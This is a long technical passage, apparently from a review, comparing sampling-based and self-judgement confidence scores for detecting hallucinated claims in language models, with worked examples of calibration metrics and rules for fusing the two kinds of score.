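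Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten sampled answers per question. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for P(True). They used a strong version of P(True), with a prompt that included the sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples.

The advantage is less consistent in the survey by Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. With Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.799 and P(True) had 0.727. With GPT-4o-mini on school mathematics, P(True) had 0.833 and semantic entropy had 0.735. On biographies, stated confidence did slightly better than both methods with each model.

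### Counting support for a single claim

To score atomic claims, Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B compare every claim with each of the 20 further samples. They told it to rely only on the sample, not its own knowledge. Here the sample must entail the claim, but the claim need not entail the sample, because a biography can support a claim while containing much else.

In GEN-BINARY, each sample either supports the claim or does not. GEN-MULTI divides the samples that do not support the claim into those that conflict with it and those that do not mention it, and leaves out the latter:

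GEN-BINARY = supporting / all samples

GEN-MULTI = supporting / (supporting + conflicting)

In the Brandt example, eight of the 20 biographies support the claim that she was born in Graz. If one other biography gives a different birthplace and the remaining 11 give none, GEN-BINARY is 8/20, or 0.40, and GEN-MULTI is 8/9, or 0.89.

Leaving out samples that don't mention a claim seems fair, because a biography that omits Brandt's birthplace does not contradict it. But samples rarely contradict invented details either, so an invented claim can still get a high score. Suppose the model made up the claim that Brandt joined the Leeds observatory in 1934, and 2 samples happen to repeat it while the other 18 cover other parts of her life. GEN-BINARY gives the claim 0.10, while GEN-MULTI gives it 1.00. If no sample mentions a claim, GEN-MULTI is 0/0, and the program needs a special rule.

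Each cell below gives ECE first and AUROC second.

| Model | Method | Bios | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | GEN-BINARY | 0.100 / 0.831 | 0.085 / 0.773 | 0.111 / 0.820 |
| | GEN-MULTI | 0.374 / 0.642 | 0.126 / 0.585 | 0.219 / 0.654 |
| Mistral-7B | GEN-BINARY | 0.137 / 0.819 | 0.084 / 0.801 | 0.127 / 0.813 |
| | GEN-MULTI | 0.422 / 0.650 | 0.134 / 0.617 | 0.266 / 0.642 |
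| Qwen2-7B | GEN-BINARY | 0.109 / 0.838 | 0.063 / 0.819 | 0.095 / 0.825 |
| | GEN-MULTI | 0.417 / 0.656 | 0.116 / 0.628 | 0.210 / 0.644 |

GEN-MULTI was worse on both measures in all nine comparisons. For Llama3-8B on Bios, its ECE was 0.374, against 0.100 for GEN-BINARY, most likely because it gave very high scores to many invented details.

The Brier scores support this explanation. GEN-MULTI's Brier score in the same test was 0.373, almost identical to its ECE, and the two measures differ by at most 0.006 in all nine cases. They would be equal if every score were 0 or 1, since both would then be the share of claims with the wrong score. GEN-MULTI's scores were therefore probably saturated near 0 or 1, much like the stated confidence of small models. GEN-BINARY had a Brier score of 0.178 in that test, well above its ECE.

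GEN-MULTI's ECE is lowest on LongFact, as is that of the 0-to-10 ratings, but GEN-MULTI's AUROC is no better there than on the other datasets. GEN-BINARY's ECE varies much less across the datasets, and its AUROC is the highest of the study's five methods in eight of the nine cases. Knowing whether the samples mention a claim is evidently useful, even when none of them contradicts it.

### True details that the samples leave out

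GEN-BINARY's treatment of silence also lowers the scores of some true claims, because a model can be certain of a fact but rarely mention it. A short biography has room for only some of the facts a model has learned. Suppose Brandt did win a minor prize in 1951, and the model would name it correctly every time if asked. The prize might still appear in only three of 20 biographies, for a score of 0.15.

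Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why generative confidence dips in the middle of a response, where specific details tend to appear. Vague statements, such as the claim that someone is famous, recur in many samples and receive high confidence scores.

Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about each claim directly. A language model writes questions that the claim could answer, such as "Where was Ilse Brandt born?", and the original model answers each question three times. Most answers to this example will name a birthplace, so they can be compared with Graz. For each question, they compute the semantic entropy of the answers together with the original claim, then average it over the questions.

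They tested the method on 150 claims GPT-4 had made about 21 people. The method had a higher AUROC than an adapted version of P(True) and than simply asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) gave slightly better accuracy after more than the most doubtful 20% of cases were rejected. The test was small, and the method needs several extra queries for every claim. A badly chosen question can also assume part of the claim is true. If the model is asked when Brandt joined the Leeds observatory, it may answer 1934 every time even if she never worked there.

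### Sampling noise, temperature and cost

With a finite number of samples, agreement is only an estimate. If the model would support a claim in a share p of all possible samples, the standard error of the score from K samples is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/K)

For a claim with p = 0.4, the standard error of the score is about 0.11 with 20 samples and 0.22 with five. Even with 20 samples, the score will often be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples, and it would still be about 0.05 with 100 samples.

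Sampling noise lowers AUROC by putting some claims in the wrong order. It also adds its variance, p(1 − p)/K for K samples, to the expected Brier score. When p = 0.4, this is 0.012 with 20 samples and 0.048 with five. GEN-MULTI is often noisier because it discards most of the samples. If only one sample mentions a claim, the score is either 0 or 1.

More samples do not always help much. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough for semantic entropy. When Rivera and colleagues used the share of the most common rating as the confidence score, ECE fell only from 0.246 with two samples to 0.226 with ten, so sampling noise cannot have been the main problem.

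Agreement also depends on temperature, which divides the model's logits before they become probabilities. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1. The more likely answer has a probability of 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and 0.84 at 0.25. At temperature zero, every sample gives that answer, so the agreement score rises from 0.6 to 1, although the model is no more likely to be right. Kang and colleagues warn that agreement at low temperatures can reflect the sampling method rather than the model's knowledge. But if the temperature is too high, the samples will contain mistakes that the model would rarely make in normal use.

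There is no standard sampling temperature. Zhang and colleagues used 1, as did Farquhar and colleagues, while Gabriel and Wang used 0.7, so an agreement score of 0.8 does not mean the same thing in every study. Rivera and colleagues found that the SelfCheckGPT version had its lowest ECE at temperature 0.5, with slightly higher values at 0 and 1. Self-Detection, a method in Kang and colleagues' comparison, instead rewords the question five times.

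Generative scoring took longer in the Atomic Calibration study because it involves both generating samples and comparing them. A response with 30 claims needs 30 discriminative judgements, whereas generative scoring with 20 samples needs 20 new responses and 600 checks of whether a sample supports a claim. For semantic entropy, comparing every pair of samples means 45 pairs for ten samples and 190 for 20. Kuhn and colleagues reduce this number by comparing each new sample with only one member of each existing group. Their entailment model is also much smaller than the models that write the answers, so generating the samples takes most of the computation.

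### Errors that recur in every sample

Extra samples cannot reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 further samples have the same meaning. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

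Tan and colleagues then measured how well several methods separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the average AUROC over four models and two datasets.

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.91 | 0.81 |

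The result for semantic entropy follows largely from the test's design. Tan and colleagues selected the repeated errors because all the sampled answers to each question agreed, so correct answers can hardly score better on agreement, and AUROC can hardly exceed 0.5. The P(True) result is more informative. P(True) was worse than semantic entropy on varying errors in all eight comparisons, but better on repeated errors in seven of them. This is good evidence that a model's judgement of an answer can contain information that agreement lacks, without which combining the two would gain nothing.

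A second model can also help, because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore combined two classifiers, one using the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer and the other using those of a second model that read it. This raised AUROC from 0.729 to 0.829 for Llama 3.1 8B's repeated errors on SciQ, even though the classifiers were trained on a different dataset.

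### Replacing the samples with a single answer

A model computes a probability for every token it generates, so the probabilities from one answer may contain much of the information that sampling provides. Sequence likelihood is the simplest way to use these probabilities, but even with *LitCab*'s correction for length, it gives unimportant words as much weight as names and dates. MARS gives more weight to the tokens that answer the question. In Kang and colleagues' tests on two models and three tasks, the AUROC of MARS was always within 0.04 of semantic entropy's, although MARS needs only one answer.

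Gabriel and Wang go further and use only the first token of the answer, after skipping punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute the entropy H. The confidence score is

φ = 1 − H / ln 100

φ is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. An even split between two tokens gives 0.85, so φ would need recalibration before anyone could read it as the chance that the answer is correct.

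On the trivia questions described earlier, φ had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among ten samples and 0.700 for stated confidence. It scored higher than agreement in all six combinations of model and dataset, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. Combining φ with agreement in a logistic regression raised AUROC by another 0.021 on average.

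Some of φ's advantage probably comes from noise in the agreement score. Agreement among ten samples can take only 11 values, and its standard error is about 0.15 when the true agreement is 0.4. More samples might close the gap. Gabriel and Wang did not test sequence likelihood or P(True), so the experiment does not show whether the first token is better than other measures that need no further samples.

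The method also depends on very short answers, in which the first token often determines which person or place the model will name. A biography of Ilse Brandt will probably begin with "Ilse" whatever birthplace it gives, so the first token can't replace sampling for claims in longer texts. It also can't catch a false answer that the model begins with high confidence. But for short factual questions, a method that generates ten extra answers should at least outperform φ to justify the extra computation.

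## How the two kinds of confidence differ in the same model

Tan and colleagues found that P(True) can catch some errors that agreement misses. The Atomic Calibration study compares the two families across all kinds of claims.

### How closely the scores agree

Zhang and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between each pair of their five methods, which measures how similarly two methods rank the same claims (1 means identical order, 0 means no relationship). Methods correlated more strongly within a family than across families. The researchers conclude that the two families capture different aspects of uncertainty, which would explain why combining scores across families improved calibration but combining two discriminative scores did not.

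Some of this pattern follows from how the methods work. GEN-BINARY and GEN-MULTI count the same 20 samples, so an unusual batch affects both. DIS-SINGLE and DIS-CONTEXT use similar prompts, so a tendency to answer "True" raises both scores. A weak correlation between families does not show that each adds information about correctness, because a random number would also correlate weakly with the other scores. Showing that requires testing whether one score still helps predict correctness when the other is known.

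The correlations were higher for whole responses than for single claims, which can result from averaging. Suppose each score has a response-level part, which is the same for every claim in a response, and a claim-level part, which is specific to each claim. The response-level part might reflect how obscure the person is. Suppose also that the response-level parts of the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, the claim-level parts are unrelated, and the claim-level part has three times the variance of the response-level part. Then the correlation between the scores is 0.8/(1 + 3), or 0.20, for single claims and 0.8/(1 + 3/30), or 0.73, for averages over 30 claims. Two methods could therefore flag the same biographies as unreliable but different claims as wrong.

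### Model size

Zhang and colleagues also compared DIS-RATING, the 0-to-10 rating, with GEN-BINARY in models of different sizes.

| Model | DIS-RATING: ECE on Bios | GEN-BINARY: ECE on Bios | DIS-RATING: AUROC on LongFact | GEN-BINARY: AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.268 | 0.100 | 0.669 | 0.773 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.742 | 0.737 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.445 | 0.137 | 0.679 | 0.801 |
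| Mistral-8x7B | 0.153 | 0.123 | 0.726 | 0.763 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.415 | 0.109 | 0.626 | 0.819 |
| Qwen2-57B | 0.232 | 0.105 | 0.713 | 0.783 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.114 | 0.112 | 0.771 | 0.766 |

On biographies, the larger models' ratings were much better calibrated, while the ECE of GEN-BINARY barely changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at assessing their own output. On LongFact, however, the ECE of the ratings worsened from 0.035 to 0.042 between the smaller and larger Llama models, and from 0.035 to 0.061 between the smallest and largest Qwen2 models.

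AUROC changes more consistently with model size. On all three datasets, the largest model in each family had a higher AUROC than the smallest for DIS-RATING and a lower one for GEN-BINARY. In Llama3-70B and Qwen2-72B, DIS-RATING ranked claims slightly better than GEN-BINARY on LongFact and WildHallu, but still clearly worse on biographies. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that repeated errors make up a greater share of mistakes in larger models. So the clear advantage of sampling in small models may not hold in much larger ones.

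Each model judged claims from its own responses, so models of different sizes judged different claims. Having every model judge the same claims would show how much of the improvement comes from better judgement. The size comparison also includes only one discriminative method, the ratings. P(True) might change less with size, since its AUROC was already higher than the ratings' in the small models.

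### Position in the response

Zhang and colleagues divided each response's claims, in order, into five equal parts to see how confidence changes over a response. Average discriminative confidence fell over the response for all three methods. Generative confidence was lowest in the middle and recovered towards the end.

The decline contrasts with a 2023 study by Tianhang Zhang and colleagues, which measured confidence by token probabilities and found that it rose during long responses. This is probably because token probabilities depend on all the preceding text. If a biography has already placed Ilse Brandt in Leeds, a later sentence about her Leeds colleagues becomes more probable, even if she never worked there. The discriminative prompts in the Atomic Calibration study, by contrast, show the model a claim without the rest of the response.

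The two families' scores therefore differ most in direction near the end of a response, where vague closing remarks raise the generative scores. The discriminative scores are lower there, and whether they are better calibrated depends on how accurate the late claims are.

### Is a model better at generating or judging?

The difference between the two scores is related to the generator-validator gap, in which a model can produce one answer most often but rate another highest. In one test, a model's top generated and top validated answers matched in only 592 of 1,000 cases. Researchers disagree about whether generation or validation deserves more trust.

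*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* predicted that judging would be easier than generating on many tasks, and Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason to use discriminative methods. Gekhman and colleagues (2025) also favour the validator in their work on hidden knowledge. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, summarise that work as showing that much of what a model knows appears in its judgements but never in its sampled answers. West and colleagues (2024) argue the opposite in "The Generative AI Paradox: What It Can Create, It May Not Understand". Li and colleagues (2024) address the inconsistency itself by training models on examples where the generator and validator agree.

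These positions concern different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap. The factual gap is between recalling a fact and recognising it, the computational gap is between finding a solution and checking it, and the aesthetic gap is between producing good work and recognising it. A model that checks proofs well may still be poor at recognising a false birthplace.

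The comparison also depends on how researchers score the generator. Rodriguez and colleagues use the probability of the whole answer, which depends on how common an answer is as well as how correct it is. A model will usually say "heart attack" rather than "myocardial infarction", even when both answer the question. Asked for an example of a noble gas, it may name helium far more often than krypton, though both are correct.

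Rodriguez and colleagues correct for this by also asking the model for an incorrect answer. They imagine an agent that is unsure which answers are valid but never gives one that it believes to be wrong, or, when asked for a wrong answer, one that it believes to be right. For such an agent,

P(valid) / (1 − P(valid)) = r · P(answer | asked for a correct one) / P(answer | asked for an incorrect one)

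The factor r compares how readily the agent would give the answer as an incorrect one if it believed the answer was incorrect with how readily it would give it as a correct one if it believed the answer was correct. If both depend equally on how common the answer is, r is about 1. Suppose the model names helium with probability 0.50 when asked for a noble gas and 0.025 when asked for something that isn't a noble gas. For krypton, the probabilities are 0.04 and 0.002. The first probability is 20 times the second for each gas, so P(valid) is about 0.95 for both, although the model names helium over 12 times as often as krypton.

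Before correction, the correlation between the log-probability of an answer and the validator's log-odds was 0.16 for following instructions, 0.34 for Python code and 0.32 for naming members of a category. The correction raised these to 0.25, 0.39 and 0.48. A version that needs less computation, which divides by the probability of the answer without any prompt, gave 0.44, 0.22 and 0.50, lowering the correlation for code. Some of the measured gap is therefore an artefact of comparing a frequency with a judgement. The results don't show whether the generator or the validator is generally better, because the study focused on tasks where the validator was stronger and excluded models with weak validators.

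Counting samples solves only part of this problem. It combines different wordings of one answer, but different true answers still split the samples, so krypton will appear in few of them.

### A bound on generation errors

A theorem in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, links generation to a classification task. It divides all plausible strings into a set V of valid strings and a set E of errors. Half of the test examples are valid strings, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and the other half are errors drawn uniformly from E. The classifier calls a string valid if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The theorem says that

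generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to strings above the threshold and the share of the training data those strings make up.

The proof considers the two kinds of classification mistake separately. Suppose the classifier accepts a share a of all the errors. The model generates each one with probability above 1/|E|, so together they have probability at least a. Now suppose the classifier rejects valid strings that make up a share b of the training data. The model must generate strings below the threshold with probability at least b − δ. Valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so errors account for at least b − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the two parts shows that the model generates errors with probability at least a + b − |V|/|E| − δ. Here a + b is twice the classification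 error rate, because each kind of example makes up half the test.

If the classification error rate is 10%, |V|/|E| is 0.001 and δ is 0.01, the model must generate errors at least 18.9% of the time. This lower bound is close to twice the classification error rate only when errors greatly outnumber valid strings and δ is small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that the result holds even with error-free training data and does not depend on the Transformer architecture. δ is plausibly small for a base model, which is trained only to predict text, because if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities could reduce the training loss. But Vempala, in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that later training destroys this calibration by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer.

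The bound does not show that a model's self-judgement is calibrated, because its classifier applies a threshold to the model's own generation probability instead of asking the model whether a string is correct. The theorem also uses "calibration" in a different sense, as a condition on the total probability the model gives to a large set of strings. Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, also defines it as a condition on the generative model, so P(True) could be badly calibrated without affecting either result. The test errors are also drawn at random, whereas a model judging its own answers has to assess mistakes that it gave enough probability to generate.

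### Learning to recognise a fact before recalling it

Davidson and colleagues studied how the factual gap develops by teaching eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. Each fact had ten differently worded training sentences. The researchers then asked each model to name the cure, and separately asked it whether the right cure and a wrong one were correct.

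The models learned to verify facts before they could generate them. When training continued on unrelated facts, generation accuracy fell sharply and verification accuracy fell more gradually. Models were also retrained on sentences that replaced the original answer with a new one but did not state that the original was now wrong. They soon generated only the new answer but accepted both when asked.

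Davidson and colleagues found similar gaps in commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct score half the time, but when asked to judge scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If these verdicts are independent and the model judges a correct and an incorrect score separately, it would accept only the correct one 70% of the time, only the incorrect one 2.4% of the time, and both about 10% of the time. Increasing the reasoning effort did not close the gap.

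Models also had trouble rejecting answers that were true at a slightly different time. When asked whether a song had held a particular position on the US singles chart in a given week, they were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held that position a week earlier or later.

This is good evidence that models can recognise facts they cannot reliably recall, but it does not show that discriminative confidence is better than generative confidence. Generation accuracy measures how often the model is right, while generative confidence only has to be low when the model is wrong. A model that gives a different wrong score each time is bad at generation, but the disagreement among its answers is a useful sign that they may be wrong. The researchers also supplied the incorrect scores in the experiment, and Kadavath and colleagues found that models have more difficulty judging their own answers.

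### Four combinations of high and low scores

When both scores are high, the model has usually learned the fact well, as with the capital of France. But it may instead have learned a common misconception, which it repeats in every sample and rates as true when asked.

An answer can have a high discriminative score and a low generative score because it is a true detail that the model rarely mentions, such as Brandt's prize. It can also have these scores because it is an outdated answer that the model still accepts but no longer gives.

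The reverse can happen when a model gives a stock answer. When asked for the occupation of an obscure person, it might answer "politician" every time but give that answer a low P(True). If both scores are low, the answer is probably a guess, as when the model gives Brandt a different birthplace in each biography and assigns each one a low P(True).

The counts in the table, worked out from the totals in *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026), show how accurate each combination was in one test. Llama 3 8B answered 500 TriviaQA questions and got 205 wrong. The generative score measured how little five further samples contradicted the answer. Chauhan set the threshold for each score where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, at 0.754 for the generative score and 0.996 for P(True). The high threshold for P(True) shows how inflated its scores were.

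| P(True) | Agreement | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 202 | 35 | 85% |
| High | Low | 29 | 23 | 56% |
| Low | High | 35 | 28 | 56% |
| Low | Low | 29 | 119 | 20% |

Of the answers with a high P(True), 80% were correct. The figure was 85% when agreement was also high and 56% when it was low, so agreement adds information when P(True) is reduced to high or low. The exact value of P(True) might already contain some of that information. Two noisy measurements of the same thing could also produce this pattern, so the table does not show by itself that the scores detect different kinds of error. Both scores were high for 35 of the 205 wrong answers.

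### Which errors each scorer misses

The DECK taxonomy, published in June 2026, sorts errors by consistency between samples and by token-level confidence. Token-level confidence is based on the probability of the words the model wrote, not on its judgement of the answer.

Chauhan's experiments blur this distinction by grouping P(True) with token probabilities, because both require access to those probabilities. They then use whichever score in the group has the highest AUROC, which was P(True) in seven of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

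| Type of error | Consistency | Token confidence | Scorers that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Low | High | Token confidence |
| Entrenched | High | High | Consistency and token confidence |
| Confabulation | Low | Low | Neither |
| Knotted | High | Low | Consistency |

The last column follows from the definitions, so Chauhan tested the taxonomy with a separate language model as a judge. In principle, a judge can detect all four types if it does not share the original model's misconceptions. For Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on PopQA, 72% of the disagreements between the judge and the consistency score were Entrenched or Knotted errors, where the samples agreed on a wrong answer and the judge detected the error.

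However, a separate judge was not always better. On TriviaQA, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.844 for Llama 3 8B's answers, compared with 0.810 for the best consistency score and 0.791 for P(True). For GPT-4o's answers, P(True) scored higher than the best judge, at 0.675 compared with 0.651.

Chauhan also predicted that questions about obscure people and things would mostly lead to Confabulation, and this was the largest group for all three models tested, with 38% to 50% of answers. For questions about popular subjects, Chauhan predicted Entrenched errors, and 53% to 87% of answers scored high on both measures. But these percentages include correct answers, which also tend to score high on both, and there were only 45 questions about popular subjects, so the results are weak evidence that models repeat misconceptions about them.

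None of the scorers worked well on 500 unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset. GPT-4o invented an answer to about 91% of them. The best of 15 scorers had an AUROC of 0.528, and P(True) had 0.331, well below chance. The grading counted only expressions of uncertainty as correct, so the AUROC measures whether responses such as "I don't know" score higher than invented answers. This test may not suit P(True), because it is unclear what it means for "I don't know" to be true. Still, the AUROC stayed between 0.41 and 0.61 however the scorers were weighted, and Chauhan recommends filtering out unanswerable questions before scoring.

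## Rules for combining two scores, and when an average beats both

In Chauhan's test, P(True) and agreement together predicted accuracy better than either did alone, but sorting scores into high and low loses most of their detail. Fusion computes one confidence score from the exact values. The simplest fusion rules are fixed formulas, and the choice of formula affects how high the combined scores are and how they rank the claims.

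### Four simple rules

Let A and B be two confidence scores for the same claim. For the claim that Ilse Brandt was born in Graz, A is P(True), which is 0.9, and B is the claim's support among the samples, which is 0.4. The table applies four rules to this claim and to a second claim with both scores at 0.6.

| Rule | Formula | Brandt claim (0.9 and 0.4) | Second claim (0.6 and 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
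| Equal-weight average | (A + B)/2 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | the lower of A and B | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Product | A · B | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Harmonic mean | 2AB/(A + B) | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The average ranks the Brandt claim above the second claim, the minimum and the harmonic mean rank it below, and the product gives a tie. The rules can therefore have different AUROCs on the same pairs of scores. They differ in how much a high score can make up for a low one. In an equal-weight average, 0.1 more on one score cancels 0.1 less on the other. The minimum depends only on the lower score, while the harmonic mean uses both but is never more than twice the lower one.

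The difference is largest when no sample supports a claim. Suppose Brandt's 1951 prize appears in none of the 20 biographies, but its P(True) is 0.9. The average is 0.45, while the other three rules give 0. A score of 0 is right if the model invented the prize, but wrong if the prize is real and the model just rarely mentions it.

Another problem with the product is that it gives the chance of two independent events both happening, while A and B are estimates for a single event. If both scores are 0.9, the product is 0.81, although nothing in either score justifies going below 0.9. The product may still rank claims well. It has the same AUROC as its square root, the geometric mean (0.6 for the Brandt claim), because taking a square root does not change the order of the claims. Recalibration can correct the product's low values.

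An average can also give the two scores different weights:

C = αA + (1 − α)B

Here α is a number between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues chose it using a separate validation set of labelled claims. Chen and Mueller set the weights by hand in BSDetector, at 0.7 for consistency among samples and 0.3 for self-judgement, which would give the Brandt claim 0.55. They also write that the 0.7 should be larger the more one trusts the model's judgement of itself. But in their formula, a larger value gives that judgement less weight, so either the formula or the explanation is presumably a mistake.

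Both of BSDetector's inputs are averages too. The consistency score is an average over five samples, each scored with a weight of 0.8 on similarity according to an entailment model and 0.2 on an exact match. The self-judgement score is the average of the model's replies to two multiple-choice questions about its answer, where "Correct" counts as 1, "I am not sure" as 0.5 and "Incorrect" as 0. Chen and Mueller chose this format because ratings from 0 to 100 tended to come out above 90. Two questions give only five possible averages, so the self-judgement score, which has a weight of 0.3, changes the final score in steps of 0.075.

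### Rules that penalise disagreement

An equal-weight average is 0.5 both for scores of 0 and 1 and for scores of 0.4 and 0.6. Zhang and colleagues argue that the first pair may reflect more uncertainty and propose two rules that account for the difference d = B − A.

AdjustedAlpha changes the weight on A according to this difference:

α′ = α + γd

C′ = α′A + (1 − α′)B

The constant γ is small, and the paper gives 0.1 as an example. For the Brandt claim, d is −0.5. If the weights start out equal, the weight on P(True) falls from 0.50 to 0.45, which lowers the combined score from 0.65 to 0.625.

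Although the rule adjusts a weight, it amounts to subtracting a penalty from the ordinary average. Substituting α′ into the second line gives

C′ = αA + (1 − α)B + γd(A − B) = C − γd²

because A − B is −d. The penalty for the Brandt claim is 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025, and it would be the same if P(True) were 0.4 and the support were 0.9. AdjustedAlpha always moves weight towards the lower score.

DampedFusion multiplies the average by a factor that shrinks as the scores move apart:

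C′ = C · (1 − k|d|)

With the paper's example of k = 0.02, the factor for the Brandt claim is 0.99 and the score is 0.6435.

Both rules can only lower a score, and only when A and B disagree. With the example constants, AdjustedAlpha can subtract up to 0.1 from a score, and DampedFusion can subtract up to 0.01 from an equal-weight average. Zhang and colleagues tuned both constants on the validation set, but the paper does not list the values. If DampedFusion did much better than a plain average in a test, the likely reason would be a larger k or a different α, since a change of 0.01 is too small to matter much.

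The two rules assume that disagreement is evidence against a claim, not just a sign of uncertainty. If a claim has scores of 0 and 0.4, the average is 0.2. Greater uncertainty would be a reason to raise this score towards the overall share of claims that are true, but AdjustedAlpha lowers it to 0.184. As a rough check, answers with one high and one low score in Chauhan's results were correct 56% of the time, slightly above the midpoint of about 53% between the accuracy of answers with two high scores and those with two low ones. Disagreement therefore did not call for a lower score than a plain average in that test.

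A penalty can improve calibration when the scores are too high, even if claims with larger disagreements are not more often false. AdjustedAlpha lowers the average confidence by γ times the mean of d² in either case. AUROC is a better test of whether those claims are more often false, because it depends only on how claims are ranked, and the penalty changes the order of claims with similar averages.

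### When an average has a better Brier score than both

For the weighted average, simple algebra shows exactly when combining two scores improves the Brier score. Take one claim with outcome y (1 if true, 0 if false). The error of the average is the average of the errors:

C − y = α(A − y) + (1 − α)(B − y)

Squaring the right-hand side produces a term with the product of the two errors. For any two numbers u and v, 2uv = u² + v² − (u − v)². If u and v are the two errors, the outcome cancels in u − v, which leaves A − B. The result is

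(C − y)² = α(A − y)² + (1 − α)(B − y)² − α(1 − α)(A − B)²

Averaging over all the claims gives

Brier(C) = α · Brier(A) + (1 − α) · Brier(B) − α(1 − α)D

where D is the mean of (A − B)², a measure of how much the two scores disagree.

If the Brandt claim is true, the scores of 0.9 and 0.4 have squared errors of 0.01 and 0.36, with a mean of 0.185. The average score of 0.65 has a squared error of 0.1225, which is 0.0625 lower. If the claim is false, the two squared errors are 0.81 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.485. The average score then has a squared error of 0.4225, which is also 0.0625 lower. The gain is the same in both cases because it depends only on how far apart the two scores are.

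Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves the same identity for any number of forecasts and for all kernel scores, a family of measures that includes the Brier score. In the forecasting literature, a "linear pool" is a weighted average of probabilities. Krüger traces the squared-error version of the identity back to at least 1983.

The identity guarantees that the average does at least as well as the two scores do on average. Someone who already has the better score needs more than that. Let A be the better score, and let G be the gap Brier(B) − Brier(A). The identity then becomes

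Brier(C) = Brier(A) − (1 − α)(αD − G)

The average beats A only if G is less than αD. With equal weights, the gap must be less than half of D. The best weight for A is

α* = 1/2 + G/(2D)

with a cap at 1. At this weight, the Brier score falls by (D − G)²/(4D). If G is as large as D or larger, the best weight is 1, and no average of the two scores can beat A alone.

For Llama 3 8B on biographies, Zhang and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.178 for GEN-BINARY (the share of samples that support a claim) and 0.290 for the 0-to-10 ratings, so G is 0.112. Suppose D is 0.16, which corresponds to a typical difference of 0.4 between the two scores. The best weight for GEN-BINARY is then 0.5 + 0.112/0.32, or 0.85, and the weighted average has a Brier score of 0.174. An equal-weight average would score 0.194, worse than GEN-BINARY alone.

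The weighted average in the paper also had a Brier score of 0.174. The paper reports neither α nor D, so the match is consistent with the assumed value but does not confirm it. However, the identity implies that D was at least about 0.155, allowing for rounding, because with a smaller D no fixed weight could have brought the Brier score down to 0.174.

On WildHallu, the dataset of entities from users' queries, the same two methods had equal Brier scores of 0.152, and their weighted average reached 0.130. When the two Brier scores are equal, the gain from averaging is α(1 − α)D, which is at most D/4, so D must have been at least about 0.09. If α was close to a half, the two scores disagreed much less than on biographies, yet averaging them gained 0.022, compared with 0.004 on biographies. The ratings' poor Brier score on biographies offset nearly all the benefit of the disagreement.

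Disagreement alone doesn't make averaging helpful, because errors in the weaker score also create disagreement. Suppose B is a copy of A with added random noise of mean zero and variance 0.05. The noise raises B's Brier score by 0.05 and makes D equal to 0.05. G and D are then equal, so the best weight for A is 1 and B adds nothing. For B to help, some of the disagreement must come from cases where A is wrong and B is closer to the truth.

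The weight α does not have to be very precise. Its distance from the best weight, squared and multiplied by D, is the increase in the Brier score. When D is 0.16, an error of 0.1 in α adds only 0.0016, while an error of 0.35, the distance from 0.85 to equal weights, adds about 0.02. A modest set of labelled claims may therefore be enough to choose α, provided they resemble the claims to be scored. A weight tuned on biographies would be a poor choice for WildHallu, where the two methods did equally well.

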